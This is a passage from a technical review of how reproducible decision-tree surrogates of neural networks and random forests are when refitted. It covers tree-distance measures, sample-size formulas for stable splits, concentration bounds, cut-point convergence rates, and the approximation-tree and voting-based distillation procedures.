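The measures above either ignore partial matches or ignore the tests. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, by Bertsimas and Digalakis, defines a distance between two trees that grows gradually as their paths become more different. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Encode the paths.** For each path from root to leaf, record the lower and upper bound it places on every numerical feature, the categories it allows for every categorical feature, and the predicted class. A feature that the path never tests keeps its full range.
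2. **Price each pair of paths.** For a path with bounds lⱼ and uⱼ and another with bounds l′ⱼ and u′ⱼ, where feature j has a range of width rⱼ, the cost is

   d = Σⱼ (|uⱼ − u′ⱼ| + |lⱼ − l′ⱼ|) / (2rⱼ) + λ · 1[the classes differ].

A categorical feature adds to the distance between two paths the share of its categories that one path allows and the other doesn't. A different prediction adds λ, which the paper suggests setting to 2D for trees of maximum depth D. A linear programme then quickly pairs each path of the smaller tree with a different path of the larger one, so that the total distance is as small as possible. This total includes, for each leftover path, the share of the range it allows, summed over the features it tests. The total is then divided by 2ᴰ(2D + λ), an upper bound on the distance between two trees of depth D.

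Suppose ages run from 20 to 80 and cholesterol from 100 to 300. Tree A tests age first. It predicts "healthy" for patients aged 50 or under, and for the rest it predicts disease if their cholesterol is above 200. Tree B tests cholesterol first. It predicts "healthy" for patients with cholesterol of 200 or below, and for the rest it predicts disease if they are over 50. Both trees predict disease exactly when a patient is over 50 and has cholesterol above 200.

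Their disease paths have the same bounds, so matching them costs nothing. Each tree has two healthy paths left:

| | Tree B: cholesterol ≤ 200 | Tree B: cholesterol > 200, age ≤ 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree A: age ≤ 50** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Tree A: age > 50, cholesterol ≤ 200** | 0.25 | 1 |

The 0.5 arises because the upper bounds on age differ by 30 years out of a range of 60, and those on cholesterol by 100 out of 200. Each difference is half of the range, and the formula halves it again to 0.25. Pairing the paths along the diagonal from the top left gives a total of 1.5. The other pairing gives 0.5, and the distance is the smaller of the two totals. With D = 2 and λ = 4, the upper bound on the distance is 32, so the scaled distance is 0.5/32, or 1.6%.

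Scaled distances tend to be small because few pairs of trees come near the upper bound. When Bertsimas and Digalakis moved thresholds at random by half of the allowed range on average, the expected distance was 12.5%. In one of their medical examples, they used ordinary cross-validation to train one tree on half of the data and another on all of it. One tree had depth four and split on five features, while the other had depth two and split on two features. The distance between them was 11.2%. Bertsimas and Digalakis's own method chose two trees that used the same features, with one threshold shifted by about 7% of its range, and these were 0.18% apart.

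The distance depends on each feature's range rather than on how patients are distributed within it, so one patient with a cholesterol of 600 would widen the range and make every difference in cholesterol thresholds look smaller. The distance also weights all features equally. Replacing a test on blood pressure with one on race adds no more to the distance than replacing it with a similar test on heart rate, though an auditor would care far more about the first change.

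### Selecting a stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis also use the distance to choose a tree. They consider a hospital that trains a model on early patients and retrains it when more data arrive, with no teacher model. They resample the early data many times and train a first collection of trees with various depths and minimum leaf sizes. They then train a second collection in the same way on all the data. They score each tree in the second collection on its average distance from the first collection and its accuracy on held-out cases. They discard any tree that another beats on one score and at least equals on the other. At most nine trees survived on any data set, and the average was five. The user picks one according to how much accuracy she is willing to give up.

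The six data sets concern thrombosis, sarcoma, trauma care, heart valve replacement, spleen injury and breast cancer, and range from 569 to 35,954 patients. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Averaged over the data sets, the most accurate surviving tree had an AUC of 0.80 and 56 nodes, while the most stable one had an AUC of 0.763, about 4.6% lower, and 44 nodes. The average distance was 38% lower for the most stable tree. Compared with an ordinary cross-validated tree, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC on three of the six data sets.

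The 38% is a reduction in the quantity the method minimises. It shows that the chosen tree is close to many others, but does not measure how often a complete rerun would choose the same tree. To use the method on a surrogate, an analyst could train both collections on pseudo-samples and replace accuracy with fidelity.

### When two trees are the same explanation

Trees A and B from the distance calculation show how much the measures can differ. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 400 are over 50 and have cholesterol above 200, 400 have neither risk factor, 100 have only the age risk factor, and 100 have only the cholesterol risk factor.

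| Measure | Result for trees A and B |
|---|---|
| Same feature at every split | No |
| Same features used somewhere in the tree | Yes |
| Prediction agreement | 100% |
| Region stability | 40% |
| Dice-Sørensen index, with each path as a rule | 0.33 |
| Scaled path distance | 1.6% |

Region stability is 40% because the trees share only the disease region. The other 600 patients get the same prediction from both trees, but for different reasons. For example, tree A classifies a 45-year-old with a cholesterol of 150 as healthy because of her age, while tree B does so because of her cholesterol.

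Whether A and B are the same explanation therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. They are the same for someone who wants to know which patients the surrogate labels as diseased. Someone who explains individual predictions by reading out the path would give different explanations for most patients, and region stability is the measure to report for that use. Someone who reads the root as the most important feature would also draw different conclusions from A and B.

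An auditor who asks whether a network relies on race needs a narrower measure, the share of refits in which race appears. If race appears in none of 100 trees, an auditor would reach the same answer from any of them, even if no two have the same structure. If race appears in 14 of the 100, two auditors with one tree each will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). It is best to define "same" before refitting, because an analyst who defines it afterwards can make almost any set of trees look stable.

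### How many refits to run

A share estimated from repeated refits has its own sampling error. If a structure appears in a share p̂ of R independent refits, the Wilson 95% interval for its true frequency is

(p̂ + z²/2R ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)) / (1 + z²/R), with z = 1.96.

For 86 of 100 refits, this gives 78% to 91%. More refits narrow the interval slowly:

| Refits | With the structure | 95% interval |
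|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 86 | 78% to 91% |
| 500 | 430 | 83% to 89% |
| 1,000 | 860 | 84% to 88% |

Twenty refits can reveal serious instability but are too few to measure it. A hundred give a rough estimate, though not one precise enough to compare procedures with similar stability. If one procedure produces its most common tree in 86 of 100 refits and another does so in 78, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

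An estimate of prediction agreement depends on which test inputs and which refits are sampled. Turney shows that, for one pair of trees, the standard error from n random inputs is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.005 with 10,000 inputs. Over m independent pairs of refits, the standard error of the average agreement is at most 0.5/√m, or 0.05 with 100 pairs. It reaches this bound only if each pair agrees on every input or on none. If agreement varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.02, 25 pairs give a standard error of 0.004.

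An analyst can also compare every pair of refits, which gives 4,950 pairs for 100 refits. Each tree appears in 99 of these pairs, so they are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval for the average difference far too narrow. The analyst can instead resample the 100 trees and recalculate the average each time.

Even if all 100 refits give the same tree, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

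## How many synthetic samples a split needs

An analyst can easily have the network label another 100,000 synthetic patients, so she needs to know when to stop. The number of samples needed to choose a single split depends mainly on how much better the best candidate scores than the second best. Zhou and colleagues (2018) showed how to calculate the sample size from that gap. They used random forests as teachers, but the calculation requires only the outputs of a fixed teacher, so it also works for a neural network.

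### From a lead to a sample size

Take one leading split and one rival, and suppose the network gives each patient a hard label, y = 1 for diseased and y = 0 for healthy. Let p be the share of diseased patients on a patient's side of a split. The weighted Gini index of the split is then the average of 2(y − p)² over the sample. The rival's index minus the leader's is therefore also an average, with one term per patient:

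2(y − p_rival)² − 2(y − p_leader)²

The average of many such terms is approximately normal. If d is the observed gap, μ the true gap and σ the standard deviation of one patient's term, then d has mean μ and variance σ²/n. Zhou and colleagues derive a normal limit of this kind for any number of classes, and for both class probabilities and hard labels.

Now suppose a second analyst refits the split on her own pseudo-sample of n points and observes a gap d*. It has the same distribution as d and is independent of it, so the variance of d* − d is σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n. Zhou and colleagues predict d* from d accordingly, as a normal variable with mean d and variance 2σ²/n. The rival comes out ahead in the refit if d* is negative, which has probability

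Φ(−d√n / (σ√2)).

To bring this probability down to α, the analyst needs

n′ = 2z²σ²/d²

points, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for α = 0.05). In their 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues give this formula for the average losses of any two surrogates. Anyone who codes the test from the 2018 version should note that its printed inequality lacks a minus sign, so that any lead at all would pass.

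With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Gap d | Rivals at that gap | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 13,500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.35 million |
| 0.01 | 99 | 54,000 |

A σ of 0.5 is realistic. In the earlier example where age and cholesterol tie, σ is 0.59. The 80% of patients with both risk factors or neither contribute nothing to the comparison, and the others contribute between 1.2 and 1.4 in one direction or the other. At σ = 0.5, a fixed sample of 1,000 points can distinguish two splits only if the gap between them exceeds about 0.037.

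### Many rivals

The last row of the table uses a Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one rival overtakes the leader is at most the sum of the rivals' separate chances, so with 99 equally close rivals the analyst limits each chance to 0.05/99, or about 0.0005. This raises z from 1.645 to 3.29 and quadruples the sample size. Rivals far behind the leader add almost nothing to the sum. At 13,500 points, for example, a rival with a gap of 0.05 has practically no chance of winning the refit. The correction is too cautious when rivals' scores rise and fall together, as those of neighbouring thresholds do.

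If the first sample of n points is too small and there is a single rival, whose chance of winning is currently p, the sample needs to grow to n(z_α/z_p)² points, where z_α and z_p are the normal values for α and p. If p is 20% at 1,000 points, the new size is about 3,800. For several rivals, the 2018 paper suggests replacing p with the sum of their chances as a quick fix, but the result can be far off. Three rivals at 20% each sum to 60%, which gives 42,000 points where 6,400 would be enough, and a sum of 95% gives no extra points at all. The 2022 paper avoids the problem by recalculating each rival's chance at 1.1n, 1.2n and so on until the sum falls below α.

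Zhou and colleagues (2018) also shorten the list of rivals by discarding those whose chances are already small and summing over the rest. But small chances can add up. For example, 50 discarded rivals at 2% each total 100%. Discarding them does little harm if the sample then grows, since a 2% chance at 1,000 points is negligible at 10,000. If the analyst stops sampling straight afterwards, the remaining sum understates the risk.

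### Leads that are large by luck

The prediction for the refit is centred on the observed gap, which tends to be too large because the leading split is ahead partly by chance. If two splits are exactly tied, one still leads in any given sample, by 0.8σ/√n on average. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 points, this lead is 0.013. The formula then implies that 8,500 points are enough to identify the better split, but no number of points can do so because the splits are tied.

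The next table shows the consequences for one rival and a test at α = 0.05. The true lead is in units of σ/√n, the standard error of d.

| True lead | Chance that the observed lead passes the test | Chance that a refit chooses the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.1% |

A tied pair rarely passes, but when one does, a refit has a 50% chance of choosing the other split, not 5%. Across many splits at a fixed sample size, however, the chance that a lead passes and a refit then reverses it is at most about 1.5%, whatever the true lead. The analyst can also remove the upward bias in the measured gap by measuring it again for the same two splits on a fresh pseudo-sample, which played no part in choosing the leader.

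Repeated testing weakens this protection. Under the 2018 procedure, the analyst tests, adds points if the result is unclear, and tests again at the same α. Each test gives a tied pair another chance to pass. Ten tests on independent data would raise the chance from 2% to 18%. Tests that reuse earlier points raise it by less, but if the sample grows several-fold between tests, most of its points are new. Zhou and colleagues call their control of α conservative because of both the sum over rivals and the sequential testing. The sum does make the procedure more cautious, but repeated testing at a fixed α makes it less so. An analyst who plans at most five tests could run each at 1%, which doubles the required sample.

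### Ties and split oscillation

In the earlier example, age led cholesterol by 0.0027 in the first sample of 1,000 patients. The formula gives a 46% probability that a refit would choose cholesterol, and about 262,000 points would reduce this to 5%. But the two features are exactly tied in the population, so with 262,000 points the average lead would shrink to about 0.0009, and the formula would then call for about 2.2 million. The analyst would keep increasing the sample size until she reached her limit or a lead met the 5% target by luck. Either way, a second analyst would have only an even chance of finding the same split.

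Near-ties make the choice of split unstable at any practical sample size. With a limit of 500,000 points and σ = 0.5, gaps below about 0.0016 are too small to settle which split is better. If the true gap is 0.0005, two analysts who each use the full 500,000 points choose the same split about 64% of the time. In the depression questionnaire, where the teacher was a random forest, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the many questions and answer values made the best splits indistinguishable. They suggested choosing a shorter list of candidate splits in advance.

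In their preprint, Lu and Lee distinguish oscillation among a finite set of tied splits from oscillation across an interval of them, and suggest running the search many times to see which pattern appears. They assume that each of m tied splits appears in 1/m of the runs, but the shares can be unequal because sampling error determines which split wins. If two of three tied splits divide almost all patients the same way, their scores rise and fall together, and the third split wins about half the time.

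Ties can also occur within one feature. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (Banerjee and McKeague, 2007) gives the example of an output equal to x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The two best cuts, at −0.71 and 0.71, are equally good. A network that assigns high risk to both very low and very high body weight could produce the same pattern. If the root splits at 0.71, the best cut in the larger child is at −0.65, and if the root splits at −0.71, it is at 0.65. The two trees pick out nearly the same extremes, but a reader who looks only at the root sees a threshold for high weight in one tree and for low weight in the other.

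### The variance formula

The variance formula in Zhou and colleagues' 2018 paper omits a source of error. A Gini index weights each child node by its share of the points, and this share is itself an estimate from the same pseudo-sample. The derivation treats the shares as known constants. Their random variation is of the same order as the other errors, so it does not become negligible relative to them as the sample grows. The appendix of the journal version keeps the same formula.

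The resulting error can make the sample too small or too large. For age against cholesterol in the earlier example, the formula gives a variance per patient of 0.328 instead of the correct 0.344, so the calculated sample size is 5% too small. For age against the electrocardiogram, it gives 0.608 instead of 0.418, so the sample size is 46% too large. The analyst can avoid this error by calculating each patient's term in the comparison, as defined above, and taking the variance of those terms. The 2022 paper estimates σ this way from the losses at individual points.

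The normal approximation also requires enough points on both sides of each split. When an edge split separates ten points from 10,000, its score depends heavily on those ten, so its calculated chance of being chosen in a refit may be far off.

### Bounds that do not assume normality

Work on data streams addressed a similar problem earlier, without a teacher model. Domingos and Hulten (2000), in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, describe a system that builds a tree from records that arrive continuously, tens of thousands per second. The algorithm must decide when it has seen enough records to fix a split. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of n independent values that lie within a range of width R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no more than

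ε = R√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

below the observed average. The algorithm splits once the lead exceeds ε, which takes R² ln(1/δ)/(2d²) records. The resulting tree is asymptotically almost identical to the one that an ordinary greedy algorithm would grow from unlimited data.

With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and d = 0.01, Hoeffding's bound gives about 15,000 records. The normal formula gives 13,500, but it doubles the variance to account for a second sample. Hoeffding's bound does not include this doubling because it concerns whether the leader is truly better. Without the doubling, the normal formula gives only 6,800.

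A range of 1 is also too narrow for the Gini index, because one patient's term in the comparison of two splits can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The terms are also not independent, because each contains shares estimated from the whole sample. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues (2013), in *Decision Trees for Mining Data Streams Based on the McDiarmid's Bound*, pointed out that researchers had applied the same Hoeffding bound to every splitting measure, including information gain and the Gini index. They replaced it with a bound based on McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function of independent points as long as replacing one point cannot change its value by much.

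For two classes, replacing one patient changes the Gini index of a split by at most 2/n, and so changes the difference between two splits by at most 4/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

n = 8 ln(1/δ)/d²,

or about 240,000 points for a gap of 0.01. This is 18 times the figure from the normal formula. The bound holds at every sample size, including for edge splits, but it takes no account of σ. Two splits that send nearly all patients the same way have a small σ, and the normal formula takes advantage of this. An analyst with thousands of labelled points on each side of a split can estimate σ well, and the normal formula is usually the better guide for her.

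### Choosing the feature and placing the cut

The calculations so far treat each candidate split as a fixed pair of feature and threshold. Finding the exact threshold can take far more points than finding the right feature.

Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and the network gives each patient a risk score. The other features scatter the scores around the average for each age with a standard deviation of 0.25. In one case, the average rises steadily from 0 at age 20 to 1 at age 80. In the other, it jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at age 50. The best cut is at 50 in both cases. With squared error as the splitting score, the sample-size formula gives the number of points needed for 50 to beat a nearby rival reliably:

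| Average score by age | Rival cut at 56 | Rival cut at 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 5,100 | 1.2 million |
| Jump at 50 | 100 | 630 |

The difference arises because, on a smooth curve, scores are flat around the best cut. If the rival cut is a small distance h away, the two cuts put a share of patients proportional to h on different sides, so σ² is proportional to h. On a smooth curve the gap d is proportional to h², so the required n is proportional to h/h⁴, or 1/h³. The uncertainty in the cut with n points is therefore proportional to n^(−1/3). At a jump, the gap is proportional to h, so the required n is proportional to 1/h and the uncertainty is proportional to 1/n.

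Banerjee and McKeague prove the cube-root rate for a single cut chosen by least squares. Their theorem requires a unique best cut, an average curve that is smooth with a non-zero slope there, and a smooth, positive density of inputs near it. For a feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimated cut ĉ and the best cut c satisfy

n^(1/3)(ĉ − c) → (a/b)^(2/3) · argmax over t of {W(t) − t²},

where W is a random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion) that runs in both directions from zero. The constant a grows with the scatter around the curve at the cut, and b grows with the slope of the curve. In the steady-rise example a and b are equal, and the 95% range for the cut is about ±6 years with 1,000 points and ±0.6 years with a million. A thousandfold increase in the sample narrows the range only tenfold.

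Lu and Lee claim the much faster rate of 1/n for distillation. Their approximate 95% interval extends 3(b − a)/(2(n − 1)) on either side of the estimated cut, where a and b are now the ends of the feature's range. For ages 20 to 80 and about 1,000 points, this is ±0.09 years. The claim assumes, as mentioned earlier, a unique best split, uniform sampling and a teacher averaged down to one feature.

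The proof considers the sampled point nearest to the true best cut, and the distance between the two shrinks like 1/n. The greedy algorithm chooses a point that scores at least as well as this nearest point, and Lu and Lee conclude that the chosen point is just as close to the best cut. This does not follow, because where the score curve is flat, a more distant point may score better in the sample. In their simulation, the interval covered the true cut about 95% of the time with 500 or more points, but the teacher was a step function, for which the 1/n rate is correct.

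That rate is not guaranteed even in their own setting of a one-feature teacher. If the output rises in a straight line with no scatter, the chosen cut depends on the average outputs on its two sides, which vary with which inputs are sampled. The standard deviation of the cut is then about 0.29/√n of the feature's range, or 0.55 years with 1,000 points, and Lu and Lee's interval would contain the true cut about 13% of the time. Banerjee and McKeague warn more generally that an interval that assumes a jump is misleadingly narrow if the curve is smooth.

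The cube-root rate usually applies to a tree with several features. The other features scatter the network's outputs around the average curve, as label noise would. That curve is usually smooth even if the network gives hard labels, because the share of patients labelled as diseased tends to change gradually with age when other features also matter. The 1/n rate applies if the average output jumps at the cut. A random forest's output consists of steps, but a forest of many trees has so many small steps that its average curve may behave like a smooth one at realistic sample sizes.

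Choosing the feature is easier than locating the cut. An error of order n^(−1/3) in the cut worsens the splitting score by only about n^(−2/3), again because the score is flat near its best value. This is small compared with the sampling error of order n^(−1/2) when comparing two features. So an analyst may find that age is reliably the best feature while its cut still moves by several years. She should compare features at their best cuts and report the spread of the cut separately. If she counts ages 50 and 51 as rival splits, she will reach her sample limit at almost any node where the curve is smooth.

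Banerjee and McKeague note that the ordinary bootstrap gives wrong results when used to estimate the spread of cut points, although drawing smaller subsamples without replacement is valid. In distillation, the analyst can draw new pseudo-samples instead of using either method.

### Why a fidelity guarantee needs fewer points

Some distillation methods come with a guarantee that requires far fewer samples than the sizes above, because it covers fidelity and not structure. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, use four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families as teachers. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the teacher on at most a share ε of inputs.

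The argument is easiest to follow for trees that make no errors on the sample. A tree that disagrees with the teacher on more than a share ε of inputs matches it on all of m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If there are |H| possible trees, the chance that any such poor tree survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

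Ozaki and colleagues extend the bound to trees that misclassify up to k examples in the sample. In their experiment, four language models fill in "he" or "she" in sentences that give a person's period of birth, location and occupation. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a tree with three internal nodes needs 132 sentences if it makes no errors, and 235 if it may make ten. The bound assumes that some tree of the allowed size matches the model exactly, which is doubtful for the smallest trees, since only trees with 18 internal nodes reached zero errors on the sample for all four models.

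The guarantee covers every tree that fits the sample well enough, so it does not determine the tree's structure. In the example of age and cholesterol, the two small trees each match their network on 98% of patients, so both would satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.02, although one has age at the root and the other cholesterol. Fidelity does put a lower limit on semantic stability, because two trees that each disagree with the network on at most a share ε of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 2ε. The two small trees reach this limit, since they disagree on 4% of patients. With ε = 0.2, two refits might agree on only 60% of inputs and still both meet the guarantee.

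The sample size needed for fidelity is proportional to 1/ε, and the analyst chooses ε, while the sample size needed for structure is proportional to 1/d², and the gap d depends on the network and the input distribution.

Ozaki and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported averages. The most common rule in the extracted trees linked nurses to "she", with a frequency of 0.50, followed by the rule linking industrialists to "he" at 0.18. These figures pool trees from different models, so they do not measure how often refitting to the same model produced the same rule. An analyst could remove the pseudo-sampling variance altogether here by having the model label every possible sentence, since five periods, nine locations and eight occupations allow only 360.

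## Procedures that grow the same tree from a new synthetic sample

Most networks have too many possible inputs for an analyst to label them all. She usually has to label a sample, and a colleague who repeats her work will draw a different one. Several procedures try to make their two trees match by using more labels from the teacher, the model being distilled, to choose each split. Nearly all the evidence that these procedures work comes from teachers that were random forests, not neural networks.

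### Approximation trees

Zhou and colleagues (2018) build the split test into a greedy tree algorithm and call the result an approximation tree. At each node, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It collects the original training rows that reach the node. For each feature, the candidate cuts are the midpoints between neighbouring values in those rows.
2. It invents inputs by copying the same rows and adding noise, and keeps only the copies that still satisfy the tests above the node. The teacher labels them.
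3. It finds the leading candidate and estimates the chance that a fresh sample would put a rival ahead.
4. If this chance exceeds the tolerance α, it draws as many more points as the test asks for and compares again.
5. It makes the split once the test passes. If the number of points reaches a cap first, it takes whichever candidate is ahead.

The algorithm then moves on to the two child nodes and continues down to a maximum depth. When the teacher is a forest, a rule based on the forest's variance can stop the growth earlier.

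Refits can choose exactly the same threshold if the candidate cuts come from the real data. If the real patients at a node are 51, 54 and 60 years old, the candidate cuts on age are 52.5 and 57 in every refit. An ordinary tree algorithm would take its cuts from the synthetic patients, so two refits would almost never share an exact threshold on a continuous feature. Using the real data also gives fewer candidate cuts, which reduces the correction for multiple comparisons.

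Zhou and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated data. They drew 1,000 points with five features distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the class probabilities with a function that is almost a tree. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on these points, kept it fixed, and distilled it 100 times at each of three caps on the number of points per node, with α = 0.1. All 100 refits had the same structure with a cap of 1,000,000, but not with caps of 10,000 or 100,000.

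The surrogates agreed with the forest on about 95% of labels, and raising the cap did not significantly change this. An analyst who measured only fidelity would have had no reason to use more than 10,000 points. Zhou and colleagues chose a nearly tree-shaped function for the simulation to check the method under ideal conditions, but some nodes still needed close to a million points.

### Eight data sets

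On real data, Zhou and colleagues compared approximation trees with a baseline modelled on earlier distillation work. The baseline draws one pseudo-sample at the root, nine times as large as the training set, and uses it for every split. The approximation tree can draw up to 500,000 points for each split. Both choose from the same candidate cuts and have at most five levels of splits. The teacher is always a forest of 200 trees. Two trees count as the same only if every feature and threshold match.

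| Data set | Features | Baseline: distinct trees in 100 refits | Baseline: most common tree | Approximation tree: distinct trees in 100 refits | Approximation tree: most common tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 88 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model | 18 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 30 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |
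| Abalone | 10 | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| Car | 6 | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |

The baseline almost never grew the same tree twice. For the questionnaire, it had 4,500 points at the root, or about 280 on average for each of the 16 nodes on the lowest level of splits. Zhou and colleagues expect that the baseline would match their method if it started with enough points to give every node as many as their method does. The improvement therefore seems to come from the extra points, and the test identifies which nodes need them.

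The improvement also varies between data sets. Two analysts who distil the questionnaire forest independently would get the same tree about 74% of the time. For the car data the figure is between 5% and 7%, although that data set has the fewest features. The two most common trees for white wine appeared 30 and 28 times, which is what a near-tie at one split would produce.

The tolerance α applies to one split, but a full tree of this depth has 31. Zhou and colleagues point out that if each split had a 5% chance of changing, the whole tree would reappear in only about 20% of refits. At the 10% they allowed, it would reappear in 4%. Every data set did better than 4%, so most splits must have been far more stable than α required. To keep the risk for the whole tree below 5%, an analyst could divide the 5% among the 31 splits, giving each an α of 0.0016. With a single rival, this takes about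 5.3 times as many points as α = 0.1. Another option is to test whole trees against each other, as Zhou, Xu and Hooker did in 2022.

The methods hardly differed in fidelity here either. All the trees agreed with their forests on about 80% of cases or more. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues report that changing the cap left accuracy and fidelity unchanged, so the cap affects only how reproducible the tree is.

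### The questionnaire and the defendants

Zhou and colleagues suspected that many of the leading splits for the questionnaire were too close to separate even with 500,000 points, yet the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 refits. Both can be true, because a leading split fails a test at α = 0.1 even if a competing split has only a 12% chance of replacing it in a refit.

The count of 86 comes from refits that all start from the same respondents. Only 28 of the 836 respondents reach one of the lowest splits in the published tree. However many points the algorithm draws there, they are all noisy copies of those 28 people, and the candidate cuts also come from their answers. Drawing more points removes the randomness in the copying, but it cannot show which question would have come next if the clinic had recruited 28 other people.

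Reproducibility matters more for the tree distilled from the random forest that predicts reoffending in Broward County, because Zhou and colleagues intended it for investigating racial bias. The published tree splits on race at the fourth level, for 918 of the 7,214 defendants, and the three levels above use only age and the number of prior offences. An auditor would want to know how often the split on race reappears, since splits on lower levels are usually the least stable. The refit counts cover eight other data sets, so the auditor would need to repeat the distillation and count the trees that split on race at any level.

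### The test with a neural network

The only experiment on structural stability with a neural teacher is in the journal version and uses the small breast cancer network with five hidden units. Zhou and colleagues distilled this network 100 times with a cap of 5,000 points per split and 100 times with a cap of 50,000, then compared the top four layers of the trees. The higher cap made the trees more reproducible, and the procedure produced fewer distinct structures than the fixed-sample baseline. Zhou and colleagues add that satisfactory results may require more points than analysts often use.

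This network was easy to distill because most of its outputs were close to 0 or 1. A larger network with outputs spread between 0 and 1 could need many more points, but we can't estimate how many from this experiment.

### Repeating each split and taking a vote

Lu and Lee's procedure, the knowledge distillation decision tree, chooses splits by repeated sampling instead of the test. Inside each node, it draws about 100 fresh pseudo-samples and records the best single split for each. It chooses the feature that appears most often in these splits and cuts at the mode of that feature's recorded cuts, the value around which they are densest. After applying the split, it repeats the process in the child nodes, usually with samples 90% as large as on the level above.

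They prefer the mode to the mean because a few stray cuts can shift the mean, and because the mean can be a cut that no sample supports. In the earlier example, where the output is x² and the best cuts are −0.71 and 0.71, the mean would be close to zero, the worst place to split. But the mode does not settle the tie between the two cuts, because the peak at −0.71 will be higher in some runs and the peak at 0.71 in others.

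Voting over many samples can make two analysts more likely to choose the same feature. If there are two candidate features and the better one wins in 60% of single samples, two analysts who each draw one sample choose the same feature 52% of the time. If each analyst instead takes a vote over 100 samples, the better feature wins each vote about 98% of the time, and the analysts agree about 96% of the time. If the features are exactly tied, the analysts agree only half the time, with or without voting.

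However, pooling the 100 samples into one would use the labels more efficiently than voting, and would choose the better feature 99.4% of the time. A vote ignores the size of the lead in each sample, so for near-ties, voting over 100 samples is only about as accurate as pooling 64. But voting also shows how stable the split is without a separate experiment, because the vote shares estimate its stability.

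Combining the cuts from separate samples can locate the best cut more precisely than pooling the samples. When the average output changes smoothly with the feature, a sample 100 times as large narrows the spread of the cut only 4.6-fold, by the cube-root rule. Averaging 100 separate cuts would narrow it tenfold if they scatter evenly around the best one. Lu and Lee use the mode instead, which ignores stray cuts but loses part of this gain because it is usually a noisier estimate than the mean.

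### The part of the tree that Lu and Lee stabilise

Growing a large tree this way takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee use repetition only for the splits near the top, which they call interpretable nodes. Below them, an ordinary greedy algorithm grows large subtrees from a single pseudo-sample. These subtrees, which are not meant to be read, keep the predictions close to the teacher's.

To decide how many splits to stabilise, Lu and Lee calculate an explanation index for each one:

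XIᵢ = (nᵢ/n)Δᵢ / Δ

Here nᵢ/n is the share of real observations that reach node i, Δᵢ is the improvement in the splitting score at that node, and Δ is the weighted sum of these improvements over the whole tree, including its subtrees. An analyst might add stabilised splits until their indices sum to 70%.

The index can show that the readable part of a tree explains little. On Boston house-price data, the stabilised splits accounted for 74.5% of the improvement when the teacher was a random forest. When the teacher was a support vector machine, which separates classes or fits values with a smooth function of all the features, they accounted for only 26.3%, and the unstabilised subtrees accounted for the rest. A fidelity score for the whole hybrid tree would therefore be a poor measure of how well the few splits that a reader sees match the teacher, and an analyst should calculate fidelity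 separately for the top of the tree.

Lu and Lee tested stability on a simulated function of two variables. They drew 50 points from it, trained a random forest on them, and distilled the forest into a tree with nine stabilised splits. Eight of the splits used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth did so in 97% of them. The cuts also clustered tightly. These percentages describe single draws at one node, with everything above it held fixed, so they do not measure how often the whole tree reappeared. But a feature chosen in 97% of single draws will practically never lose a vote over 100 draws, so the features at the top of this tree should reappear in almost every rerun.

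In the same simulation, Lu and Lee also compared the accuracy of the tree distilled from the forest with that of an ordinary tree fitted directly to the 50 points. Over 100 repetitions, the median squared error against the true function was 12.14 for the distilled tree and 20.32 for the ordinary one. Learning from the forest, which can supply unlimited labels, therefore recovered the function better than learning from 50 points. This result does not show whether voting makes the tree more reproducible, which would require a comparison with an ordinary tree grown from one large pseudo-sample of the same forest.

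Besides these two kinds of teacher, Lu and Lee distilled a weighted average of eight models and a survival forest, but no neural network on its own. They developed the method for small teachers trained on about a thousand cases or fewer, and warn that a single tree may be an inefficient way to interpret a deep neural network. They found 60,000 points per sample sufficient with fewer than about 20 continuous features. This figure is only a starting value, because the number of points needed depends on how close the leading splits are.

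### One target tree for the whole input distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani also draw new inputs at every node, but they first fix a distribution P over the entire input space. They fit P to the training data as a mixture of Gaussians, with the features independent within each component. To split a node, they draw n inputs from P, restricted to inputs that pass the tests above it, have the teacher label them, and choose the split with the best estimated gain.

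Because the features are independent within each cluster, the algorithm can sample directly inside a node. Suppose the node contains patients over 50 with cholesterol above 200. The algorithm picks a cluster, favouring those with more probability in that region, and then draws the age from a bell curve cut off below 50 and the cholesterol from one cut off below 200. A node five levels down therefore gets as many points as the root.

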